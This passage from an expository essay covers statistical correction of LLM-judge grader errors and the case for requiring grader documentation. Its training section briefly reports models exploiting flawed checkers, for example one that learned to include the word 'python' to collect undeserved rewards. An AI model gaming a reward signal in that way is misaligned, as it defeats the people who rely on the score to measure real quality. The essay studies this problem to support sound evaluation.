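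Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ unacceptable answers, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ acceptable ones. For the company, the three bracketed terms are 0.00024, 0.00026 and 0.00011. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.041, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.58. Assuming the grader is perfect would give an interval from 0.57 to 0.63, which excludes the corrected rate.

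Grading more answers, even a million, would narrow the interval only to about 0.44 to 0.56, because the other two terms depend on the labelled set alone. Narrowing it to 0.45 to 0.55 would take about 640 labelled answers instead of 400.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with the same sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

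Someone building a labelled set can also choose how to divide it between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Lee and colleagues recommend roughly:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

With an observed pass rate of 0.60, 400 labels should cover about 214 unacceptable and 186 acceptable answers, which is close to the equal split in the documentation. With a pass rate of 0.85, they should cover about 94 unacceptable and 306 acceptable answers, because sensitivity has more influence on the result when most answers are acceptable. If the test set is very large, this makes the interval about 17% shorter than an equal split would. Since q₀ and q₁ are initially unknown, the method begins with a pilot of, for example, ten answers of each kind.

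In practice, nobody knows which answers are acceptable until people have labelled them. Taking the unacceptable answers only from those the grader failed would make its specificity look too high, because the unacceptable answers it wrongly passed would be missing. Separating acceptable from unacceptable answers is easiest for a developer who already has a large stock of labelled answers.

The correction also isn't always the best use of human labels. If the company had its own teachers judge 400 randomly chosen answers and ignored the grader, it would get an interval of about plus or minus 5 points, narrower than the corrected one. For a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, the method by Lee and colleagues can beat the same number of direct human judgements only if both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met that threshold, although GPT-4.1-mini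 did on AlpacaEval, an easier task. The correction is most attractive when someone else has already paid for the labels, as the maker has here.

### Prediction-powered inference

The main alternative, prediction-powered inference (PPI), does not use sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the answers that the user wants to assess, and the grader judges all of them. The user then corrects the grader's average by the average difference between the human and automatic verdicts:

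estimate = (grader's pass rate on unlabelled answers) + (human pass rate − grader's pass rate on labelled answers)

If the grader passes 64% of the unlabelled answers and 60% of the labelled ones, and people pass 50% of the labelled ones, the estimate is 0.64 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.54. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight if it is less informative:

estimate = (human pass rate) + w × (grader's pass rate on unlabelled answers − grader's pass rate on labelled answers)

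A weight of w = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference (PPI), and with w = 0 the estimate does not use the grader. The user calculates the w that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor grader does little harm to the estimate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity correction when the labels are a random sample of the same data. On Chatbot Arena comparisons with 10% of the cases labelled, the 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the other correction, which is most of the possible range.

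However, PPI can give a wrong estimate if the labels come from a different set of answers. In the maker's maths test, teachers passed 50% of the answers and the grader passed 60%, so PPI would subtract 10 points from any result. If 80% of the company chatbot's answers were acceptable, the grader would pass 78% of all the answers, and PPI would give 68%. The correction by Lee and colleagues would give the right figure, (0.78 − 0.30)/0.60 = 80%.

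PPI++ is the better choice for users who can label a random sample of their own answers. The sensitivity and specificity correction suits users who have only the maker's labels, if the grader errs at the same rates on their answers as on the maker's.

### Error rates from another domain

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the share of answers that are acceptable, but they can depend on the kind of answer. Suppose the company corrects a score for writing feedback with the figures for maths. If 30% of the feedback is acceptable, the grader passes 57% of it (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.45). Correcting this with the maths figures gives 45%, with an interval from about 37% to 53%, while correcting it with the figures for writing feedback would give 30%.

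The interval doesn't reveal the mistake, because it accounts for chance but not for using the wrong error rates. Occasionally the result is impossible, which is a warning. With the maths figures, an observed pass rate below 30% or above 90% implies a true rate below 0% or above 100%. If chance can't explain such a result, the error rates don't fit the data.

The company should not report a corrected average if its answers are outside the tested domain, if the grader's version differs from the documented one, or if the interval for J comes close to zero. It should also not apply the abstention rule before calculating the average, since the documented sensitivity and specificity are based on all verdicts.

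### Ranking two systems

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for two systems, it shrinks the difference between them but keeps their order:

observed difference = J × true difference

As Collot and colleagues explain, this makes J a better guide than accuracy for choosing a grader to compare systems. If J is 0.6, a true gap of 10 points between two systems appears as 6. The user needs enough answers to detect the smaller gap, but the better system still tends to score higher.

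The order can change if the error rates differ. In the documentation, the grader wrongly passed 24% of chatbot A's unacceptable maths answers and 40% of chatbot C's, perhaps because C's mistakes are harder to spot. If half of each chatbot's answers are acceptable, the grader passes 57% of A's answers and 65% of C's, so C seems to be ahead by 8 points. Correcting both scores with the overall specificity of 0.70 gives 45% and 58%, which widens the false gap to 13 points.

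*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
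| Same sensitivity and specificity for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Separate PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave high confidence in the wrong model. Separate corrections avoided that mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful, and even PPI++ exaggerated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each system and the difference between the two, with intervals. A difference clearly above or below zero rules out a shared correction, but a difference near zero doesn't prove that one is safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically equal.

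Error rates differ partly because judges and the models they grade can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. If a judge and the model it grades produce the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. The paper advises measuring errors for each pair of judge and model.

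High overall agreement doesn't rule out this problem. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then used an automatic scorer to detect unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. The scorer's overall F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. Based on the scorer's labels, a prompt that expressed certainty produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. Based on the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The reference labels came from another language model, so the study shows that the two graders gave different results, but not which was right. The samples were also too small to establish that the false alarm rates differed. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would require about 292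 negative cases per prompt.

By that standard, the 60 to 70 unacceptable answers per chatbot in the invented documentation are far too few. The difference between A and C could be due to chance, but it could also be larger than it looks. The company should not publish a ranking if it has no labels for one of the systems, or if the interval for the corrected difference includes zero. If the error rates seem to differ between systems, it should correct each system's score with labels from that system.

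### Using the score in training

J also determines whether training on the score helps or harms the model. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning with a checker that makes random errors. In their model, training makes correct answers more common if J is above zero, has no consistent effect if J is zero, and makes wrong answers more common if J is below zero. They found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards. False passes did more damage than false fails. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, with J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 without errors.

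No one should therefore train against a grader whose J is zero or below. But a positive J isn't enough, because real errors are often not random. *Checking the Checkers* describes an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker.

The same review describes a checker whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers became stronger. In the invented documentation, J falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and then to 0.22. J stays above zero, but the teachers' pass rate still drops 7 points between steps 150 and 300. The company should stop at step 150, or earlier if its own teachers see a decline. If it uses a different starting model or training method, it needs to run its own short trial.

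The original error rates also become unreliable for correcting the trained model's average. At step 300, the grader passes 82% of the answers. Correcting this with the original sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70 gives 87%, but teachers pass only 55%.

### A small local check

A user can avoid relying entirely on the maker's error rates by labelling a small sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum. A check with 100 labels could go like this:

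1. Write down the decision and the result that would support it. Fix the grader's version, prompt and settings.
2. Collect 1,000 answers from the system and run the grader on all of them.
3. Choose 100 of the answers at random, without looking at the verdicts.
4. Have people label these 100 without seeing the grader's verdicts, using the definition of "acceptable" in the documentation.
5. Count the acceptable and unacceptable answers that the grader passed and failed, and compare the error rates with the published ones.
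6. Estimate the pass rate with PPI++, and use the whole interval for the decision.

Arawjo adds that a user who wants to improve the prompt needs a separate set of labels for that.

Suppose teachers find 50 of the 100 answers acceptable. The grader passes 44 of these and fails 34 of the other 50, so its local sensitivity is 0.88 and its specificity is 0.68. Both are close to the published figures, but the 95% interval for specificity is 0.54 to 0.79. The check could detect a grader that had stopped working on the company's answers, but it can't confirm a specificity of 0.70.

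The labels are more useful for estimating the average. If the grader passes 64% of the 900 unlabelled answers, the best w is about 0.53 and the PPI++ estimate is 0.50 + 0.53 × (0.64 − 0.60) = 0.52. The 95% interval is about 0.44 to 0.60, as narrow as the one from the maker's 400 labels, and it doesn't depend on the maker's domain. If the company had set a minimum of 60% acceptable answers for launching the chatbot, this result would not support a launch.

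The benefit of adding the grader depends on the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones, ρ²:

effective number of labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all answers))

Here ρ² is about 0.33, so the 100 labels are worth about 142. With the published error rates and half the answers acceptable, ρ² would be 0.375. A user with 1,000 answers could then expect these 95% intervals:

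| Human labels | Labels alone | Labels and grader |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±6 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

Comparing two systems takes more labels than scoring one. With 100 labels for each system, the interval for the difference is about plus or minus 11 points. Labelling both systems' answers to the same questions can narrow the interval, because some questions are hard for both.

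Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the grader if ρ² is below 0.2. In the invented documentation, ρ² is about 0.18 for writing feedback, so the company should count only the teachers' verdicts there. The judges that Lyu and Thompson tested on workplace tasks did worse. Even after calibration, their scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. At that level, combining 100 human labels with the judge's scores for 1,000 answers would be worth about as much as 108 human labels alone.

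## Whether grader documentation should be required

The case for requiring grader documentation rests on four claims. People rely on scores from graders they did not build. Reliability varies between graders, and between tasks for the same grader. A score alone does not show how reliable it is. Finally, the publisher can measure a grader's reliability with less work than all of its users would need to measure it separately. If these claims are true, leaving the measurement to users means they will either duplicate each other's work or, more likely, skip it.

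The publisher may be a company that releases a reward model or a team that reports benchmark results from its own judge. Critics have objected to each of the four claims, and some of their objections should change what a requirement contains.

### Users who did not build the grader

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organization, tested whether language models show racial bias when recommending houses to buyers. It scored the answers automatically, with the help of a judge model. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a significant risk that the provider would withdraw the judge and break the evaluation. Staff who checked the raw data by hand also found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA specializes in housing discrimination, and it had to discover its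 grader's limits on its own.

Readers of published scores have even less information, because they can seldom compare two sources. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the roughly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. Results reported only by the model's developer were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

One objection is that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test. This view is behind LLJ Cards, and the psychologist Samuel Messick also held it.

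This is a good argument against certificates. A card that described a grader as "validated for essay marking" could lead a school to think it needn't check the grader on its own essays. But it isn't an argument against publishing measurements. A capacitor's datasheet gives the voltage the part can withstand at a certain temperature, but doesn't guarantee that a radio built with it will work. Similarly, "passed 60 of 200 unacceptable maths answers" is the result of one test, and users can decide what it means for them.

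Messick's view affects who should write what, because only the user of a grader can explain why the maker's tests are relevant to a particular decision. A requirement that applied only to makers would therefore omit that explanation. An organization that publishes scores should also name the grader and either explain why it expects the maker's results to apply or report its own check.

### Differences in reliability that a score does not show

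Graders can differ widely. Judges given the same workplace answers accepted anywhere from 3% to 98% of them. RAND, a US research organization, warns that existing LLM judges are biased, not very robust and often out of line with experts, particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields. Users have a strong reason to want an automatic grader in these fields because experts are slow and expensive.

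A faulty grader can also lead people to blame the system being tested for the grader's errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this happening in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark with grading errors. When the answer key wrongly failed a task that an agent had confidently solved, the agent looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. Suppose an agent is right on 90 of 100 tasks and always states 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the key wrongly fails 10 of the correct answers, the agent appears overconfident by 10 points, and readers can't tell from the score that the key is at fault.

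Even work on transparency can leave out information about its graders. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 AI models. Three language models rated the documentation for each item on a list as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority rating counted. The paper reports that the whole exercise cost less than $3 and that some leading developers scored about 80%. It doesn't report how often the three graders agreed with people, so readers can't tell whether a ten-point gap between two companies is real. The team had no obvious motive to hide this, which suggests that such omissions are often due to habit.

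A practical objection is that many judges are only prompts, which developers may edit every week, so the documentation would always be out of date. Mamirov and colleagues observe that documentation often stays the same after major updates to a model. But outsiders never see scores from most versions of a prompt, so a team that changes its judge 50 times a year and publishes results from four versions would need to document only those four.

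Updating the figures can also be cheap. The team can re-score its anchor set with each new version and use a script to replace the old counts. At the prices in Sunkavalli's essay study, scoring 200 answers costs less than a dollar. The human labels remain usable until the grading criteria change. If the criteria change every week as well, scores from different weeks aren't comparable, and readers need to know that.

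Disclosure could also help people game the grader. A developer who reads that a judge overrates long answers can make their model's answers longer. Secrecy offers little protection when a model is trained against the grader, because the model can learn to exploit the weakness even if no one has read about it. Disclosure is riskier for a public leaderboard or a grader that marks people's work, where people might not discover the weakness on their own.

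Publishers can limit the risk that documentation helps people exploit a grader by choosing what to publish. Error rates by domain help users decide how far to trust the grader and reveal little about how to exploit it. The exact inputs that fool the grader mostly help people who want to cheat, so a publisher could share them only with evaluators who agree to keep them confidential. Outsiders then couldn't fully reproduce the test, which is a real loss. But withholding the error rates as well would mainly hurt honest users, since people who want to exploit the grader will look for its weaknesses anyway.

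### The cost of measurement

Suppose a company needs 400 labelled answers to measure a grader's error rates. If two people spend five minutes each on every answer, the labelling takes about 67 hours. If 50 companies do this separately for the same grader, they spend about 3,300 hours in total. If the grader's publisher labels 400 answers instead, and each company labels only 100 of its own as a check, the total is about 900 hours.

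Some of the companies will find that their answers are too different from the publisher's, and will have to label the other 300 themselves. The publisher's 67 hours of work save 50 hours for each company that can rely on the results, so the work saves time overall once two companies can. This also suggests that there is little reason to require public documentation for a judge that one company built for its own internal use, since no other company would save time.

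The calculation assumes that the publisher measures honestly, but publishers have an incentive to choose flattering tests. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), a study of AI ethics requirements, found that developers' cards focused on what their models do well and mentioned risks only superficially. It suggests that developers may see the cards merely as marketing. A publisher could test a grader in ten domains and report only the five best results, all of them accurate.

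A requirement could make selective reporting harder by asking publishers to list every test they ran and to write "not tested" for any standard domain they skipped. Publishers would still choose the individual cases, so a "maths" test might contain only simple arithmetic. Users should therefore assume that the figures come from favourable conditions. They can still use poor figures to rule a grader out, because one that misses 45% of bad answers on a test its maker chose is unlikely to do much better on someone else's data.

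Small teams may not have the resources to do all this. Writing the documentation takes the least time. In *What's documented in AI?* by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards of about 600 words in 40 minutes each on average. But those cards described existing models, and the 40 minutes would not cover new tests. On the assumptions above, labelling even 100 answers takes two people a total of 17 hours. Tracking what happens when a model trains against the grader takes far more resources, because it involves training runs and fresh labels at several checkpoints.

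Requiring every possible entry could discourage small teams from releasing graders at all. A better rule would accept "not measured" as an answer. A small team could then publish the grader's exact version, a description of the test cases and the error counts from 100 labels, without filling in the entries for calibration and training. Users would at least know what the team hadn't tested. A company that sells a grader for marking exams should have to document more than a student who uploads a reward model.

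### Whether developers fill in the forms

Model cards are an example of documentation that is encouraged but not enforced. Liang and colleagues examined about 75,000 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, though those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many of the 32,111 cards included each section, with separate figures for the cards of the 100 most downloaded models.

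| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model. Users deciding whether to trust a grader would need the evaluation and limitations sections more, but even popular models often lacked them. Software had apparently written about 85% of the environmental sections automatically, so developers may leave fewer gaps if their tools can fill in entries for them.

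Liang and colleagues identified sections by searching for keywords, which probably missed some. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, and information about evaluation under 52. A requirement should therefore fix the names of its entries, because a user comparing 20 graders can't search for the same information under dozens of headings. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards in Mamirov and colleagues' sample at least mentioned evaluation metrics, but this doesn't show that documentation has improved since 2022, because the two studies used different samples and methods.

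Calling a document a model card doesn't seem to improve it. Bhat and colleagues manually checked 132 documents for 22 kinds of information and found that more than half of the documents lacked 18 of them. Only 32% listed uses the model was unsuitable for. Hugging Face labels every model's description "Model Card", but the descriptions there contained about as much of this information as descriptions on the code-sharing site GitHub that never mentioned model cards.

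Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, a tool that shows the sections of a model card next to the developer's code and gives a warning if any are empty. They tested it with 16 data scientists, half of whom worked without it. Three of the eight with the tool added information about ethics, and none of the others did. If the tool had no effect, all three would still be in its group by chance one time in ten. Everyone had also just been told about model cards, so the experiment couldn't show whether reminders work on people who would otherwise forget.

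The experiment also tested accuracy, because the documentation participants received contained three errors. The group with the tool corrected nine errors in total, and the group without it corrected ten. Reminders may therefore get people to cover more topics without making what they write more accurate.

More recent cards still have large gaps. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten cards with a list of 43 requirements drawn mainly from ethics guidelines. Five cards that earlier studies had praised together covered 13 of the requirements, and five from popular new models together covered 11. One card reported an outside audit, and none reported a certification. Many of the requirements, such as those on environmental benefits, have little to do with whether a score is reliable, so the totals are a poor guide to how useful the cards would be for a grader, though the lack of outside checks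 is more relevant.

Mamirov and colleagues attribute poor documentation partly to weak incentives. Documentation takes time and can reveal trade secrets, the necessary information is spread across several teams, and few people can check the result. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 studies of their use, and concluded that practical difficulties often prevent the expected benefits.

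This is strong evidence against publishing a long template and hoping that developers will complete it. It is weaker evidence against a short mandatory form, because the model card studies covered voluntary documentation. Developers would probably leave fewer blanks in a mandatory form, but some might complete it with empty phrases.

### Whether documentation changes decisions

Complete documentation is of little use if nobody acts on it. Another part of the study by Liang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether anyone does. They added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared those models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models.

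| Batch | Models given cards | Change in downloads | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second, a week later | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads of the comparison models rose by 2.4% during the first test and did not change significantly during the second. The cards therefore had no visible effect in the first, larger batch and a substantial effect in the second. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the groups were so small that the difference is hard to explain with confidence.

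Downloads are also the wrong measure for this purpose. Good documentation should make people avoid a grader that doesn't suit their task, so an honest card might reduce downloads. The study doesn't show whether anyone chose a better model or used one more carefully.

Interviews offer some weaker evidence. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about their Evaluation Cards, and one policy specialist said the cards saved a huge amount of time. Saving time doesn't mean the cards changed anyone's decisions, and no study seems to show that grader documentation has led anyone to choose a better grader or reject an unreliable score.

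Researchers could test whether documentation improves decisions by giving participants a task, such as checking maths answers, and a choice of two graders, one of which is good at chat but poor at maths. Half the participants would see only each grader's overall accuracy, and the other half would see the full documentation. If 50% of the first group and 70% of the second chose the right grader, about 93 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that documentation improves decisions rests on argument. Winecoff and Bogen identify other possible benefits, such as better cooperation between teams and more careful thought by the people who write the documentation, which wouldn't depend on outside readers.

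### What official texts ask about graders

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most specific official advice in its *Best Practice* document of July 2026. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The document is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests.

The network advises evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, because automation can lead them to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they care about. It advises those who do automate to validate the scores against human judgements on a representative sample, check the grader for bias and calibration, use the same grader for every system they compare, and record each change to the procedure with its reason and effect. The advice on bias and calibration is a single sentence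 that gives no method or threshold, so a superficial check could satisfy it.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

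Princeton University's comment describes several practices in the draft that would help outsiders examine a grader. The draft says evaluators should look for bugs in the evaluation, consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. It also lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice, which would let outsiders grade the same answers again and compare the verdicts. Separately, NIST has been planning a documentation standard since 2025, with AI models and datasets as its stated subject. A reward model could count as an AI model, but a judge that consists of a prompt and some code fits neither category well.

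The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with parts of the binding AI Act. According to the network, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the result should not come from a fault in the test, it should carry over to real conditions, and others should be able to repeat it.

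If a grader passes many bad answers, the evaluation's result is wrong. If its maker tested it only on short answers, the result may not carry over to long ones. If its provider withdraws it, nobody can repeat the evaluation. A company that follows the Code therefore has a good reason to document its graders. But the Code's evaluation requirements apply to the evaluation of a model, so they do not directly oblige the maker of a separate grader to publish anything for its users.

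STREAM, a reporting standard researchers proposed for AI evaluations, is not law either. In their comparison of existing tools, Reuel and colleagues list it as partly covering what a report should contain. It has no format for data from individual test runs and no system for monitoring what developers report. None of these texts creates a general duty for makers to document their graders, though the network's advice would be a reasonable starting point for one.

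### Who could verify the entries

A false entry could be worse than a blank one, because users may rely on it. Several groups could check the entries, but they have different strengths:

| Who checks | What they can check well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Every entry, including old versions and training runs | Benefits from good results |
| Benchmark host | Error rates and calibration, on the same hidden cases for every grader | Covers only the host's own domains |
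| Outside evaluator | A sample of the published results, and domains the publisher left out | Needs money and access |
| User | Error rates on the user's own cases | Has few labels and seldom publishes them |

Benchmark hosts are well placed to check error rates because they can keep the test cases secret. NIST (2026) started a voluntary programme in July that tests AI models on hidden data in a closed environment, with common metrics and scoring. A similar programme could have each grader judge a hidden set of answers and compare its verdicts with human labels, although NIST's was not designed for graders. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the NIST centre that produced the draft guide. The company withheld the data because models tend to learn the contents of widely available tests.

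The hidden answers are harder to keep secret if the grader runs on its provider's computers, since the host has to send them there. The provider wouldn't see the human labels, but it could collect the answers and have people label them. The host would need a contract that forbids this, or a regular supply of new cases. The host can also make mistakes, as the errors in τ-bench show, so it should let publishers challenge individual labels.

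Outside evaluators can repeat part of the publisher's work. Suppose a publisher reports an error rate of 10%, and an evaluator labels 50 new cases of the same kind and finds 12 errors. If the published rate were correct, the chance of finding 12 or more would be only 0.3%. But a check of this size can miss smaller problems. If the true error rate were 20%, the evaluator would have only a 56% chance of finding at least ten errors, enough to cast serious doubt on the claim. The evaluator also has to choose the cases, because a publisher could select easy ones.

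Evaluators can check other entries without new labels. Anyone with access to a judge can swap the order of two answers or submit two identical ones. If the publisher releases the individual verdicts and human labels, anyone can recalculate the error rates and calibration. Behaviour under training is the hardest entry to verify, because an evaluator would have to repeat an expensive training run. Most users will have to rely on the publisher's word for it, so the documentation should state whether anyone else has confirmed the result.

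### Who could impose a requirement

Benchmark hosts could act first by refusing to list a score unless the submission identifies the grader and includes its error counts. They control the submission form and can reject incomplete ones without a new law. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues examined, every benchmark had an entry for the score, but optional fields were often empty. Hosts could make the grader's version a required field.

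Large customers could do the same through their contracts. A school authority that buys an essay grader can demand results on its own students' essays and notice of any new version. Small customers have less bargaining power, but they would benefit if the seller then published those results.

A legal duty to document a grader makes most sense where its verdicts directly affect people who had no part in choosing it, such as students whose exams it marks. They can't negotiate a contract or run a local check. For graders that only help developers compare chatbots, there is good reason to try hosts' rules and contracts first, because evidence that documentation changes decisions is lacking. Lawmakers would also have to avoid writing a particular measure into law too early. A law that required a low expected calibration error, for example, would reward publishers for testing their graders on easy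 questions.
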